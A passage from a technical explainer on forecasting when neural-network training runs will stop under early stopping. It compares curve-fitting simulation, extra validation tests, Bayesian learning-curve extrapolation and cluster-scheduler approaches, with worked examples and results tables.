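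where $n$ is the number of results so far and $w$ the number used for the fit. With a constant learning rate, the forecast then goes as follows:

1. Extend the fitted trend from the next validation point to $v_{\max}$.
2. At each future point, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\hat\sigma^2$, and add it to the trend.
3. Join this simulated continuation to the real results.
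4. Apply the stopping rule to the joined curve, one future point at a time, and record where it first ends the run. If it never does, record $v_{\max}$.
5. Repeat the last three steps until there are 2,000 simulated endings.

Joining the simulated points to the real ones matters because the stopping rule depends on several past results. In the example above, a forecaster at point 55 knows that the result at point 50 was unusually low. Every simulated curve includes that result, so many end at point 60.

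The method turns the 2,000 endings into one forecast by averaging the most common ones. The software divides the range from the next point to $v_{\max}$ into 200 equal intervals and counts each interval with more than 4% of the endings (more than 80) as a local mode. The forecast is the average of all the endings in those intervals, or the mean of all 2,000 if no interval has that many. The method doesn't always use the mean because a few extreme simulations can change it a lot. It doesn't use only the single most common value because, when two values are about equally common, the forecast can jump between them by chance.

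This makes the forecast steadier but can give strange results. If 30% of the simulated runs end at point 60, another 30% continue to the maximum, point 150, and the endings of the rest are thinly spread, the forecast is point 105, where hardly any runs end.

The maximum length causes a further problem because every simulated run that never satisfies the stopping rule ends there. Suppose 5% of runs reach the maximum, point 150, and the other 95% end at many different earlier points, with no more than 4% at any one point. Point 150 is then the only local mode, so the method forecasts the maximum length even though most runs stopped earlier. Showing the median and the range containing the middle 80% of endpoints would avoid both problems without extra simulation.

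Even that range would be too narrow, because all 2,000 curves share one fitted trend. Their spread reflects the noise but not the uncertainty about $a$, $b$ and $c$, which is large when there are only a few results. The simulation also draws the noise at each point independently, but in a real run, a model that does unusually well at one validation point may also do so at the next, which changes the chance of a stop.

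The variance estimate is least accurate in the first forecasts. A curve with three adjustable values can often pass almost exactly through three results, so the estimated noise is close to zero. The 2,000 simulated curves are then nearly identical to the smooth trend, and the forecast has the fault the simulation was meant to fix. With four results, the formula gives on average about a quarter of the true variance, and with ten about 70%. Dividing by $w-3$ instead of $w$ would roughly correct this underestimate from the fourth result on.

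### When the learning rate falls

A higher learning rate tends to make the validation error jump around more, because each update is larger. At a learning rate of zero, the parameters wouldn't move at all and the error would stay the same. From this, Dong and Luo take the standard deviation of the noise to be roughly proportional to the learning rate, so its variance is proportional to the square:

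$$\sigma_j^2 \propto \eta_j^2,$$

where $\eta_j$ is the learning rate at point $j$. The schedule fixes the learning rate in advance, so the software can work out how much noise to add at each future point.

In the worked example, cutting the learning rate to a tenth would reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 0.001. A result at point 50 that was two standard deviations low would then be 0.002 below the trend. By point 60 the trend has fallen by 0.006, so a later result would almost certainly beat the low one by enough to keep the run going. A forecaster who ignored the reduction in noise would expect the run to end much too soon.

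The proportional rule leaves out the noise from testing on a limited number of examples, which doesn't disappear when the learning rate falls. The 2022 version of the method accounts for this noise.

Some schedules lower the learning rate in a few large steps instead of gradually. Validation error often drops sharply just after a step, and a single inverse power curve can't fit both sides of the drop. For these schedules, Dong gives the procedure used in the 2022 version, which treats the part of the curve after each step as a new piece.

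Just after a step, the new piece has too few results for a fit, so the software keeps its last forecast. If the run reaches the forecast end before there are enough results, the software forecasts that the run will end at the next regular validation point. Once the new piece has four results, the software fits a new curve to that piece alone:

$$r(x) = a\,(x - s)^{-b} + c.$$

Here $x$ is the position in the run, measured in intervals between regular validation points, and $s$ is the position of the last validation point before the step.

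This procedure accounts for a drop in the error only after it happens. Before each cut in a step schedule, the software extends the current piece of the trend without estimating how far the error will drop. A large drop counts as an improvement under the stopping rule and can keep the run going, so a forecast that the run will end just after a planned cut in the learning rate may be too early.

### Measuring the error of a forecast

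To score a forecast over a whole run, Dong uses the average prediction error, a measure from research on database queries. On a graph of the time left against the time elapsed, the true value is a straight line that falls from the run's full duration $T$ to zero. The forecast $f(t)$ is another line on the same graph. The average prediction error is the area between the two lines, divided by the area of the triangle under the true one:

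$$E = \frac{\displaystyle\int_0^T \left|f(t) - (T-t)\right| dt}{T^2/2}.$$

The mean absolute error is the same integral divided by $T$, so

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{E}{2}\,T.$$

If $E$ is 0.5, the forecast of the time left is off by a quarter of the run's duration on average, or 25 hours for a 100-hour run.

Two simple forecasts help to put these values in context. A display that always showed zero time left would score exactly 1, since the area between the lines would be the whole triangle. A display that always assumed the maximum length would score

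$$E = \frac{2(M-T)}{T},$$

where $M$ is the duration at the maximum length. For a run that stops at point 60 of 150, that is 3.

The measure counts an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally, but they aren't equally bad for someone who has booked machines for a fixed period. A run that finishes early leaves machines idle, while one that runs late may lose its machines before it finishes. The measure also doesn't show when the errors occurred. A forecast that is far off for the first tenth of the run and accurate afterwards can get the same score as one that is slightly wrong throughout.

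### How well the method worked

Dong and Luo built the method into TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and tested it on convolutional networks, which are mainly used for images, and recurrent networks, which process sequences. According to Dong, the progress indicator was useful even when other work on the computer changed the run's speed, and it corrected its initial errors as the run went on.

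Luo restates the method in the slides from 2026 and adds no error figures. One slide plots the forecast for a single run, on a time axis of two and a half hours, to show it getting closer to the true value. Another has a sample display labelled "Transformer", but the slides don't report a test on a transformer. The numbers in that display are inconsistent. It shows 19 hours and 41 minutes elapsed, 10% of the work done, a speed of 249 U per second and an estimated total of 17.6 million U. At that speed, the run would have already done 17.6 million U of work in the elapsed time, so the total should be about ten times as high.

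More detailed figures come from the tests for the 2022 version, in which Dong and colleagues reran the 2020 method for comparison. They used a workstation with one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and no other jobs running. They trained GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They also trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a type of recurrent network, to predict groups of diagnosis codes from 48 hours of hospital records, using 20,532 training examples and 6,845 validation examples.

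They trained each network with four optimisers, which are formulas for turning the measured error into parameter updates, and three kinds of learning-rate schedule. They ran each of the 24 combinations of network, optimiser and schedule five times. Each run lasted at most 150 epochs, with a patience of 11 and a min_delta of 0.00131, both picked at random from a range.

Averaged over the four optimisers, the 2020 method had these errors:

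| Network | Learning rate | Average prediction error | Lowest and highest optimiser | Mean absolute error, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Constant | 0.35 | 0.17 to 0.53 | 17% |
| GoogLeNet | Exponential decay | 1.55 | 1.20 to 2.46 | 78% |
| GoogLeNet | Step decay | 0.48 | 0.35 to 0.73 | 24% |
| GRU | Constant | 1.27 | 0.65 to 1.94 | 63% |
| GRU | Exponential decay | 1.63 | 1.27 to 2.40 | 81% |
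| GRU | Step decay | 1.52 | 0.57 to 1.99 | 76% |

The average over all 120 runs was 1.13, so the forecast of the time left was wrong by 57% of the run's duration on average. The average was above 1 in 13 of the 24 combinations, so a display stuck at zero would have scored better in those. The best result was 0.17, a mean error of about 9% of the run, for GoogLeNet with a constant learning rate and the AdaGrad optimiser.

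The results also varied between runs with identical settings. For GoogLeNet with exponential decay and the Adam optimiser, the average over five runs was 2.46 and the standard deviation was 1.20. One good forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecast for the next run with the same settings will be good.

Part of the error arises because the method forecasts the maximum length until the third validation result. This error is larger for shorter runs. These early forecasts add 0.15 to the average prediction error if a run ends at point 60 of 150, but 1.95 if it ends at point 20, even if every later forecast is perfect. Scores from runs of very different lengths are therefore hard to compare, and a score above 1 doesn't mean that the forecasts were poor throughout.

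The method revises its forecast only at validation points, so each correction has to wait for the next validation result. This delay doesn't explain all of the error. In one GoogLeNet run with a constant learning rate, the forecast stayed far from the true value until 691 seconds into training.

These were small networks on one graphics card, and the software controlled when each run ended. On a larger project, a person may end the run before the software does, as happened with BloombergGPT, a language model for finance whose developers stopped its training early. The simulation cannot predict that decision.

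## Improving the forecast when validation results are few

The 2020 method can't revise its first forecast until the third validation result, because it needs three results to fit a curve with three adjustable values. Dong and colleagues illustrate the delay with a published 29-hour run that trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photo collection with eight GPUs. Validation points were about 19 minutes apart, so a display using the 2020 method would have shown the maximum length for the first 57 minutes.

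The first revision came only 3% of the way through the run because the run had about 90 validation points. A 90-day run with one validation point a day would get its first revision on day 3. With one point every five days, the first revision would come on day 15 and would still be unreliable.

Testing more often would give the forecast more validation results, but it would also change when the run stops, because patience is counted in validation points. A patience of 10 means ten epochs if the software tests once per epoch, but only five if it tests twice. The 2022 version of the method therefore adds tests for the forecast alone, which the stopping rule doesn't use. They slow the run slightly but don't change the number of training steps.

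### Where the extra tests go

Most of the extra tests come near the start, when the forecast is at its worst. The software spaces $n_0$ of them evenly before the first regular validation point. After regular point $j$ it adds

$$n_j = n_0\,q^{\,j}$$

more, rounded to the nearest whole number, where $q$ is at least 0 and less than 1. Dong and colleagues choose $n_0$, $q$ and the size of each test to meet three limits:

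- The fourth validation result should arrive within 20,000 U of work per GPU. The new version needs four results because its fit has four adjustable values.
- The extra tests before the first regular point should add no more than 5% to the work done by then.
- If the run goes to its maximum length, the extra tests should add no more than 0.5% overall.

Let $c_0 = gB + V/3$ be the work up to and including the first regular validation point, with $g$, $B$ and $V$ as before, and let $C$ be 20,000 times the number of GPUs. The number of extra tests before that point and the number of examples in each are then

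$$n_0 = \left\lceil \frac{4\,(1.05\,c_0 - V/3)}{C} \right\rceil, \qquad V' = \frac{3 \times 0.05\,c_0}{n_0},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the first interval is shorter than $C$, the software uses four extra tests. It always leaves at least one training batch between tests.

For GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10, $c_0$ is 53,253 U. This gives 11 extra tests in the first epoch, each on 726 of the 10,000 validation images. The limit of 0.5% then fixes $q$ through

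$$\frac{1-q^{\,v_{\max}}}{1-q} = v_{\max} \times \frac{0.5\%}{5\%}.$$

With a maximum of 150 validation points, the right-hand side is 15, so $q$ is about 0.933. The software runs six extra tests in the epoch after point 10, three in the epoch after point 20, and none after point 45.

The first revision now comes one-third of the way through epoch 1 instead of at the end of epoch 3. Until then, the forecast shows the maximum length, so the change matters most for short runs. If a run stops at point 20 of 150, this initial forecast's contribution to the average prediction error falls from 1.95 to 0.21. If a run stops at point 60, it falls from 0.15 to 0.02.

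In the ResNet-50 example, eight GPUs have a limit of 160,000 U, about an eighth of a pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The first revision would come after a little over two minutes instead of 57 minutes.

The extra tests cost more, relative to the whole, when a run stops early. For GoogLeNet the formulas give:

| Run stops at point | Extra tests made | Work added |
|---|---|---|
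| 12 | 93 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 123 | 2.8% |
| 60 | 159 | 1.2% |
| 150 | 159 | 0.5% |

The 0.5% limit therefore holds only for a run that reaches its maximum length. On a 90-day run, an extra 1.2% would occupy the whole cluster for about a day.

A forecaster could reasonably try either this exponential thinning or a straight-line reduction, which cuts the number of tests by a fixed amount each time. Dong and colleagues prefer exponential thinning because, they argue, it allows a larger $n_0$ for the same total number of tests. Their case is weaker than they suggest, because the limit on the fourth result already sets $n_0$. With 11 tests in the first epoch and the same total, a straight-line reduction would put more tests into the first 20 epochs than the exponential schedule does, and would run out of tests at about epoch 30.

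### How noisy a small test is

Testing on 726 images takes a fourteenth as much compute as testing on 10,000, but the result is noisier. Fitting one curve to both kinds of result requires an estimate of how much noisier the smaller test is.

Suppose the model would misclassify a share $e$ of all possible new images. In a test on $V$ images, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, so the measured error $\hat e$ has mean $e$ and variance $e(1-e)/V$. The true error $e$ also fluctuates as training changes the model's parameters, so it is itself random, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

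The law of total variance combines the two sources of noise. It adds the average variance for a given $e$ to the variance caused by changes in $e$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat e) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{e(1-e)}{V}\right] + \operatorname{Var}(e) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{V} + \left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)\sigma^2.$$

If a model's true error averages 20% and fluctuates with a standard deviation of one percentage point, testing it on 726 images adds sampling noise of 1.5 points, for a total standard deviation of 1.8. Testing it on 10,000 images adds only 0.4 points, for a total of 1.1. If the software treated all the results alike, it would simulate too much noise at the regular validation points, which are the only ones that can end the run.

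The software draws a new random subset for every extra test. If it kept using the same 726 images and they happened to be easy, every extra test would underestimate the error. Because most early results come from extra tests and most later ones from the full set, the error would appear to fall more slowly than it does. With new subsets, differences in difficulty tend to average out.

However, the formula doesn't account for the full validation set staying the same. If its 10,000 images are slightly easier than average, every regular result is too low by a similar amount. Most of that error cancels when the stopping rule compares regular results with each other, but the method treats it as new noise in each result.

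This makes little difference while the learning rate is high, but it could matter after the rate has fallen. In the paper's tests with exponential decay, the learning rate at epoch 60 is about 5% of its starting value, so a model that fluctuated by one point at the start would fluctuate by about 0.05 points. The simulation would still add at least 0.4 points of noise to each regular result. This noise can easily change where a simulated run stops, because the min_delta in those tests was only 0.13 points.

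### Fitting the trend and the noise together

The trend is still an inverse power curve, $a x^{-b} + c$, but $x$ now measures training progress in regular intervals because the results are no longer evenly spaced. The fourth adjustable value, $\lambda$, sets how much the model's true error fluctuates:

$$\sigma_j^2 = \lambda r_j^2,$$

where $r_j$ is the learning rate just before result $j$. The 2020 method applied this proportionality to all the noise. The new version applies it only to the fluctuation in the model and calculates the sampling noise separately.

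The software chooses $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\lambda$ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values under which the observed results would have been most probable. The exact probability of each result is an integral over every possible true error, and a product of many such integrals is hard to maximise. Dong and colleagues replace part of each integral with a normal distribution. The problem then becomes, apart from a correction that keeps the true error between 0 and 1, to minimise

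$$\sum_j \left[\ln\!\left(\lambda r_j^2 + s_j^2\right) + \frac{\left(m_j - a x_j^{-b} - c\right)^2}{\lambda r_j^2 + s_j^2}\right].$$

Here $m_j$ is the measured error, adjusted very slightly towards one half, and $s_j^2$ is its sampling variance. The fraction divides each squared distance from the curve by the variance of that result, so noisy results count for less. In the 20% example, a result from the full validation set has about 2.8 times the weight of one from 726 images. Without the logarithm, the software could account for every deviation by making $\lambda$ very large.

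This partly corrects the very low noise estimates in the 2020 method's first forecasts. The new software includes sampling noise based on the number of images, so its first simulations can't be almost free of noise. But the simulations still all share one fitted trend, and the first trend comes from four small tests in the first third of an epoch. Forecasting epoch 150 from it means extrapolating to 450 times the training done so far.

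The normal approximation needs at least nine right and nine wrong answers in each test. An error between 2% and 98% gives at least nine of each on 450 images, so the software tests on at least 450 unless the whole validation set is smaller. If an extra test gives an error outside that range, the software enlarges the subset and repeats the test. An error of 1% would require 900 images. None of the paper's runs needed this adjustment.

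As in the older version, the fit uses at most the last 50 results, but these now cover less training. At point 20 of a GoogLeNet run, they go back only about ten epochs, while the older method would use all 20. The recent part of the curve is probably the best guide to what comes next, but ten epochs is a short span from which to predict a stop that may be 40 epochs away. A forecaster who adds many tests may want a longer window.

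After the fit, the software simulates the rest of the run as before. It gives each simulated regular result the noise of a test on the full validation set.

### Results

Dong and colleagues tested the 24 combinations of network, optimiser and learning-rate schedule described in the previous section, running each combination five times. The GRU network used hospital records from the MIMIC-III database. For each run, they compared forecasts from the 2020 method, the complete 2022 method and a hybrid. The hybrid included the extra tests but fitted the curve as the 2020 method did, without accounting for how many examples each test used.

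Averaged over the four optimisers, the average prediction errors were:

| Network | Learning rate | 2020 method | Hybrid | 2022 method | Mean error of 2022 method, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Constant | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 15% |
| GoogLeNet | Exponential decay | 1.55 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 35% |
| GoogLeNet | Step decay | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 23% |
| GRU | Constant | 1.27 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 26% |
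| GRU | Exponential decay | 1.63 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 20% |
| GRU | Step decay | 1.52 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 24% |
| All 120 runs | | 1.13 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 24% |

The overall error fell by 57.5%, from 1.13 to 0.48. On a 100-hour run, that would reduce the average error in the estimated time left from about 57 hours to 24. The results also became more consistent, with the standard deviation across all runs falling from 0.84 to 0.21. The 2022 method's highest average error for any combination was 0.89, while the 2020 method's average error was above 1 for more than half of the combinations.

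An error of 0.48 is still large. Someone who guessed the total duration before the run started and never revised the guess would get the same score if it was 24% too long. A developer who has trained a similar model several times might guess that accurately without any curve fitting.

About four fifths of the overall improvement came from adding the tests, since the hybrid already reduced the error to 0.60. The rest came from the better noise model, without which the extra tests sometimes increased the error. For GoogLeNet with a constant learning rate and plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest of the four optimisers, the hybrid raised the error from 0.18 to 0.30. The full method lowered it to 0.11, the best result in the study, which corresponds to a mean error of less than 6% of the run.

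The forecasts improved much more for the GRU network than for GoogLeNet. Their average error over all schedules and optimisers fell from 1.47 to 0.47 for the GRU network and from 0.79 to 0.49 for GoogLeNet. Nearly all of GoogLeNet's improvement came from the runs with exponential decay, because the 2020 method was already almost as good with a constant learning rate or step decay.

The paper miscounts its own results. Its text gives the 2022 method 20 wins over the 2020 method in 24 tests and then lists two losses, which leaves two tests missing. The table shows 22 wins. Dong repeats the figure of 20 in the dissertation. Both losses were with GoogLeNet:

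| Test | 2020 method | 2022 method |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| AdaGrad, step decay | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The difference for Adam is too small to be meaningful, given standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.14, but the difference for AdaGrad is well outside the variation between runs. The full method beat the hybrid in 18 tests, lost in five and tied in one. Two of the losses were with the GRU network, where the full method scored 0.58 and the hybrid 0.43, and with plain stochastic gradient descent, where they scored 0.55 and 0.41. The better noise model therefore helps on average but doesn't guarantee a better forecast for a particular model.

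In the plot for GoogLeNet with Adam and a constant learning rate, the new software had its fourth validation result within 39 seconds, and its forecast improved from there. The older forecast was far off until 691 seconds. In the plot for the GRU network with RMSprop and a constant learning rate, the new software had four results within seven seconds, and its estimate of the total work was fairly accurate from then on.

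GoogLeNet's training was much harder to forecast when the learning rate decayed exponentially. In the plotted run with Adam, the new method's estimate of the total work swung up and down until 2,002 seconds, or about 17 epochs judging by the speed in the constant-rate run, and was wrong most of that time. A likely reason is that a falling learning rate flattens the curve and reduces the noise, so the stopping point depends on a part of the trend that early results don't show. Treating the unchanging validation set as a source of new noise may have added to the error. Frequent revisions didn't make the forecast reliable, and a user who booked machines based on an early estimate could have been badly wrong.

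The step-decay tests are weaker evidence than they appear. The schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at epoch 64 and again at epoch 115, but the plotted GoogLeNet run with Adam stopped before the first cut, so its learning rate was constant throughout. The run therefore didn't test the forecast on a sudden drop in the curve, which the step-decay procedure is meant to handle.

### Applying the method to larger runs

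Dong and colleagues give no upper bound on a forecast's error. They tested one kind of stopping rule, with one value each of patience and min_delta, so the error of 0.48 may not carry over to the other rules that *Statistically Significant Stopping of Neural Network Training* compared. The new version works only for classification, because its noise formula depends on counting right and wrong answers. For models that predict a continuous quantity, Dong and colleagues suggest going back to the 2020 method.

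That restriction affects language models too, since their developers usually track validation loss instead of the share of wrong answers. If the test examples are independent, the variance formula is easy to adapt. The sampling variance of the average loss is then the variance of the loss across examples, which the software can measure during the test, divided by the number of examples. The likelihood would need a matching change, and somebody would have to test whether the forecasts are still accurate.

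The default settings are also meant for small examples. The 4,000-chip run from earlier trains a 120-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens. If each example is a text of 8,000 tokens, the limit of 20,000 U per GPU comes to 80 million texts, or 640 billion tokens, which is about 5% of the planned training. The cluster would need more than three days to process them, so the developer would have to set a much lower limit to get an early forecast.

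Extra tests may also take more computing time on a large cluster than the formula predicts. The formula counts only the arithmetic, at a third of a U per example, and leaves out the time it takes to switch thousands of chips from training to testing and back. Running 11 short tests instead of one long one means making that switch 11 times instead of once.

The experiments were much smaller than large training runs. At the speed in the constant-rate test, even a full 150-epoch GoogLeNet run would have taken only about five hours on the single graphics card. Speed was fairly steady in the plotted runs, so the errors came mainly from predicting the stopping point. On a large cluster, crashes and changes in the number of chips would add more errors. Most large pretraining runs have a fixed length, so the method is more likely to be used for fine-tuning and for training smaller models.

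No independent replication or larger test appears to have followed. Dong's dissertation, published two years later, reprints the same 24 tests, and Luo's slides present the older method without the extra tests. The nearest recent work, *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026), uses measurements from the first epochs of training to predict a network's final accuracy. After one epoch of training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its best models explained 94% to 95% of the variation in final accuracy between runs. Such a forecast could help a developer decide which runs to continue, but it doesn't give the time left.

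## Using earlier runs to forecast from a short curve

Forecasters can get more results from the current run by testing more often, and they can also use finished runs, which show what shapes validation curves usually take. A forecaster who has seen twenty similar runs can rule out many endings that are consistent with three validation results alone.

Bayesian learning-curve extrapolation turns experience from earlier runs into a prior, which gives every possible curve a probability before the new run begins. Each new result raises the probability of the curves that pass close to it and lowers that of the others. The forecast is a range of curves with different probabilities, rather than a single fitted curve.

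### A forecast from three results

Suppose a run's first three validation errors are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.39, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Early stopping will end the run, with a patience of 10 and a min_delta of 0.01. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only four trends are possible and that, unlike in a real run, noise in later results doesn't affect when the run stops.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability of a trend $r$ after three results is proportional to

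$$p \times \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left[e_j - r(j)\right]^2\right),$$

where $p$ is the trend's prior probability, $e_j$ the measured error at point $j$ and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. Say that of twenty earlier runs, six followed the first trend in the table, twelve the second, and one each the third and fourth.

| Trend | Errors at points 1, 2 and 3 | Stops at point | Probability from the results alone | Share of earlier runs | Probability from both |
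|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6\,j^{-0.4}$ | 0.600, 0.455, 0.387 | 56 | 28% | 30% | 29% |
| $0.5\,j^{-0.5} + 0.1$ | 0.600, 0.454, 0.389 | 45 | 31% | 60% | 64% |
| $0.31\,j^{-1} + 0.29$ | 0.600, 0.445, 0.393 | 24 | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| $0.25\,j^{-1.5} + 0.35$ | 0.600, 0.438, 0.398 | 17 | 12% | 5% | 2% |

The first three trends all pass within half a percentage point of the results, so we can't tell from the results which is right. Using the earlier runs raises the expected stopping point from 39 to 47, reduces the standard deviation from 15 to 8, and lowers the chance that the run ends by point 24 from 40% to 7%. A single inverse power curve fitted to the three results passes through them exactly and puts the stopping point at 34, but it gives no indication that the run could actually stop at 17 or 56.

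Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the earlier runs, so it is reliable only to the extent that they resemble the new one. Suppose that the new run follows the third trend. If the fourth and fifth results land exactly on that trend, its probability rises from 5% to 93%, but the forecaster needed those two extra validation points because the prior was misleading. If no earlier run had followed the third trend and the forecaster had given it a probability of zero, no result could raise it. A simple precaution is to spread 10% of the prior evenly over all four trends. Even if every earlier run had followed one of the first two, the third would then start at 2.5% and reach 89% after the same five results.

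### Networks trained to continue a curve

A realistic prior covers far more than four curves. In 2015, Tobias Domhan and colleagues handled this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a long random sequence of curves in which likelier curves appear more often. MCMC is slow and has to start again whenever a new result arrives. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues trained a neural network, LC-PFN, to give nearly the same answer in one step (*Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, 2023).

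The network is trained on artificial curves. Software draws each curve from the prior, cuts it at a random point and gives the network only the first part. For each later epoch, the network divides the possible values into 1,000 ranges and gives each range a probability. Training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the values that were cut off. After ten million artificial curves, it can continue a real one without further training.

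Each artificial curve is a random mixture of three formulas for rising accuracy:

- a power law, $c - a\,t^{-\alpha}$
- a logarithmic curve, $c - a/\log(t+1)$
- a Janoschek curve, $\alpha - (\alpha - \beta)\,e^{-\kappa t^{\delta}}$, which approaches a ceiling exponentially

The software adds noise with a median standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. It rejects any curve whose trend leaves the range from 0 to 1 or doesn't end higher than it began. A loss falls and can exceed 1, so the software rescales the curve and turns it upside down before forecasting.

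In tests on artificial curves with the first 10% visible, the largest network gave the hidden part a higher probability than the best version of MCMC did, and took 0.05 seconds instead of 103. Adriaensen and colleagues then compared the methods on 20,000 real curves from four public collections. LC-PFN roughly tied with MCMC on one collection and ranked better on the other three. A forecaster can't work out from these rankings how large an error to expect.

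Domhan's original prior, which treated almost any parameter values as equally plausible, did clearly worse than the newer prior on three of the four collections. On the fourth, NAS-Bench-201, it did best when only a short part of the curve was visible, probably because the newer prior contained nothing like that collection's curves.

LC-PFN was intended for abandoning poor runs. The software stopped a run when its chance of beating the best model so far fell to 5% or less, and it found good models two to six times faster on 45 of 53 tasks. Forecasting a finishing date takes more work, because LC-PFN predicts each future epoch separately. A forecaster could simulate whole continuations, as Dong and Luo do, by drawing each result at random and feeding it back into the network, but Adriaensen and colleagues didn't test this. Simulating 2,000 continuations of 90 validation points each would take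 180,000 predictions, or two and a half hours at 0.05 seconds per prediction, although processing many at once would be faster.

Later versions changed what the network learns from. FT-PFN, published in 2024, also takes a run's settings, such as its learning rate, and the partial curves of other runs on the same task. *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) adds occasional large outliers to the artificial curves and makes between 2% and 60% of the runs in a task collapse, with some recovering later. Its network has 1.28 million parameters, 8.7% as many as FT-PFN, and does about as well in searches for good settings. These searches were the only test, and a search can succeed with crude forecasts as long as they rank the better runs first.

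Other researchers use real curves instead of formulas. *Tune My Adam, Please!* (2025) trains a similar network on curves from 878 tasks with up to 1,000 settings each, and varies the curves by stretching the accuracy scale without changing how the runs rank. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) builds its prior from an archive in which 40% of the curves are cut short to imitate early stopping. A developer's own archive will usually contain incomplete runs too, and a forecaster who leaves them out will overestimate how common long runs are.

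### Predicting the outcome from five epochs

One can also use earlier runs to predict how a new one will turn out, without forecasting the rest of its curve. For *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, published in August 2026, Naik, Nguyen and Singh trained 23,788 image classifiers, covering all six combinations of three kinds of network and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. In each run they recorded the loss, the training accuracy, how consistently the gradients pointed in one direction, and how fast the parameters grew.

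Their best models used a run's settings and first five epochs to predict its final accuracy, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.92 to 0.99 on runs set aside for testing. A second set predicted which runs would fail because the loss diverged or the final accuracy was below a fixed minimum.

The study predicts final accuracy and whether a run will fail, but not finishing time, because every run that didn't diverge lasted exactly 15 epochs. The forecasts also used five epochs of data, and a third of the run is a lot to observe before making a forecast.

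The high $R^2$ depends partly on how much the runs differed. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the predictions were off by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 26.9 for always guessing the average accuracy. The researchers varied the settings widely and drew many of them from near the border between success and failure. A developer comparing well-tuned runs that end within two or three points of each other would learn little from a prediction with a 3.2-point error.

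Predictions carried over poorly to a different dataset. A model trained on CIFAR-10 runs of ResNet-18 was off by 31.3 points on Fashion-MNIST runs of the same network, compared with 3.8 for a model trained on Fashion-MNIST itself. Most of that error came from the difference in typical accuracy, which was 66.8% on one dataset and 88.6% on the other. Predictions of the runs' order carried over better, with rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.89 across changes of dataset (1 would mean exactly the same order). A predicted order helps someone choosing among many runs, but not the developer of a single large run with no others to compare.

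Late failures were the hardest to catch. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the models missed 19 of the 289 failures that happened after the fifth epoch. Most of these runs looked moderately good for five epochs, then either levelled off just below the minimum or collapsed.

### What cluster schedulers tried

Schedulers, the programs that share a cluster's machines among many jobs, have a practical use for the time left. Running the jobs closest to completion first shortens the average wait. Peng, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Optimus*, built a scheduler that fits this curve to each job's training loss while it runs:

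$$l(k) = \frac{1}{\beta_0 k + \beta_1} + \beta_2.$$

The job's owner sets a threshold $\delta$, and the job is finished once the loss has fallen by less than $\delta$ per epoch for several epochs. If $k$ counts epochs, setting the slope of the curve equal to the threshold gives the approximate length:

$$k \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\beta_0\,\delta}} - \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_0}.$$

With $\beta_0 = 0.5$, $\beta_1 = 1.25$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the job needs about 42 epochs. Because of the square root, the forecast changes less than proportionally with $\beta_0$ and $\delta$. Overestimating $\beta_0$ by 20% shortens the forecast by only 8%, and halving the threshold $\delta$ lengthens the job to 61 epochs.

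Peng and colleagues plot the error in the predicted number of epochs for nine jobs, on a scale marked at plus and minus 15%. The predictions improve as each job goes on. A forecast that stayed 15% off throughout a run would have an average prediction error of 0.30, compared with the 0.48 that Dong and colleagues reached with early stopping. Optimus, the scheduler Peng and colleagues built, had an easier task, though. It used the training loss, which is available after every step, and they considered only mature models with well-tuned settings. The jobs in their sample curves also had fixed learning rates. In a test on 13 servers, Optimus beat common schedulers by about 139% in average completion time.

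*Tiresias* (Gu, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2019) argues that a practical scheduler shouldn't rely on loss curves. It shows two production jobs from Microsoft, one with spikes in its loss and one whose loss doesn't fall. It also points out that many jobs never reach their target. For example, in an automatic search for good settings, the software kills most jobs because of errors or poor results, and a curve fitted to the loss can't predict this.

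Tiresias therefore uses the distribution of earlier jobs' durations or, if there are no records, the computing time that each job has already received. It cut average completion time by a factor of up to 5.5 compared with a production scheduler, and performed nearly as well as schedulers that were given every job's length in advance. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) describes another scheduler, which used past records from the company SenseTime to cut average completion time by a factor of up to 6.5.

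Past durations also give a useful first forecast for a single run. If six similar runs stopped at points 30, 40, 45, 50, 60 and 90, and the current run has reached point 47, the forecast is 60, the median of the three stopping points still ahead. But good results for a scheduler don't show that such forecasts are accurate, because a scheduler handles thousands of jobs and can do well on average while being badly wrong about many of them.

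These systems are several years old, and it is less clear what has replaced them. Researchers are still pursuing the idea: in *Prediction-Assisted Online Distributed Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Clusters*, Luo, Liu and colleagues propose using predictions to help run the jobs with the shortest remaining time first. Recent work on extending curves, such as ICICLE, is mostly about searching for good settings. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well a loss curve predicts when a job on a modern cluster will finish.

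### Curves that don't follow the usual shape

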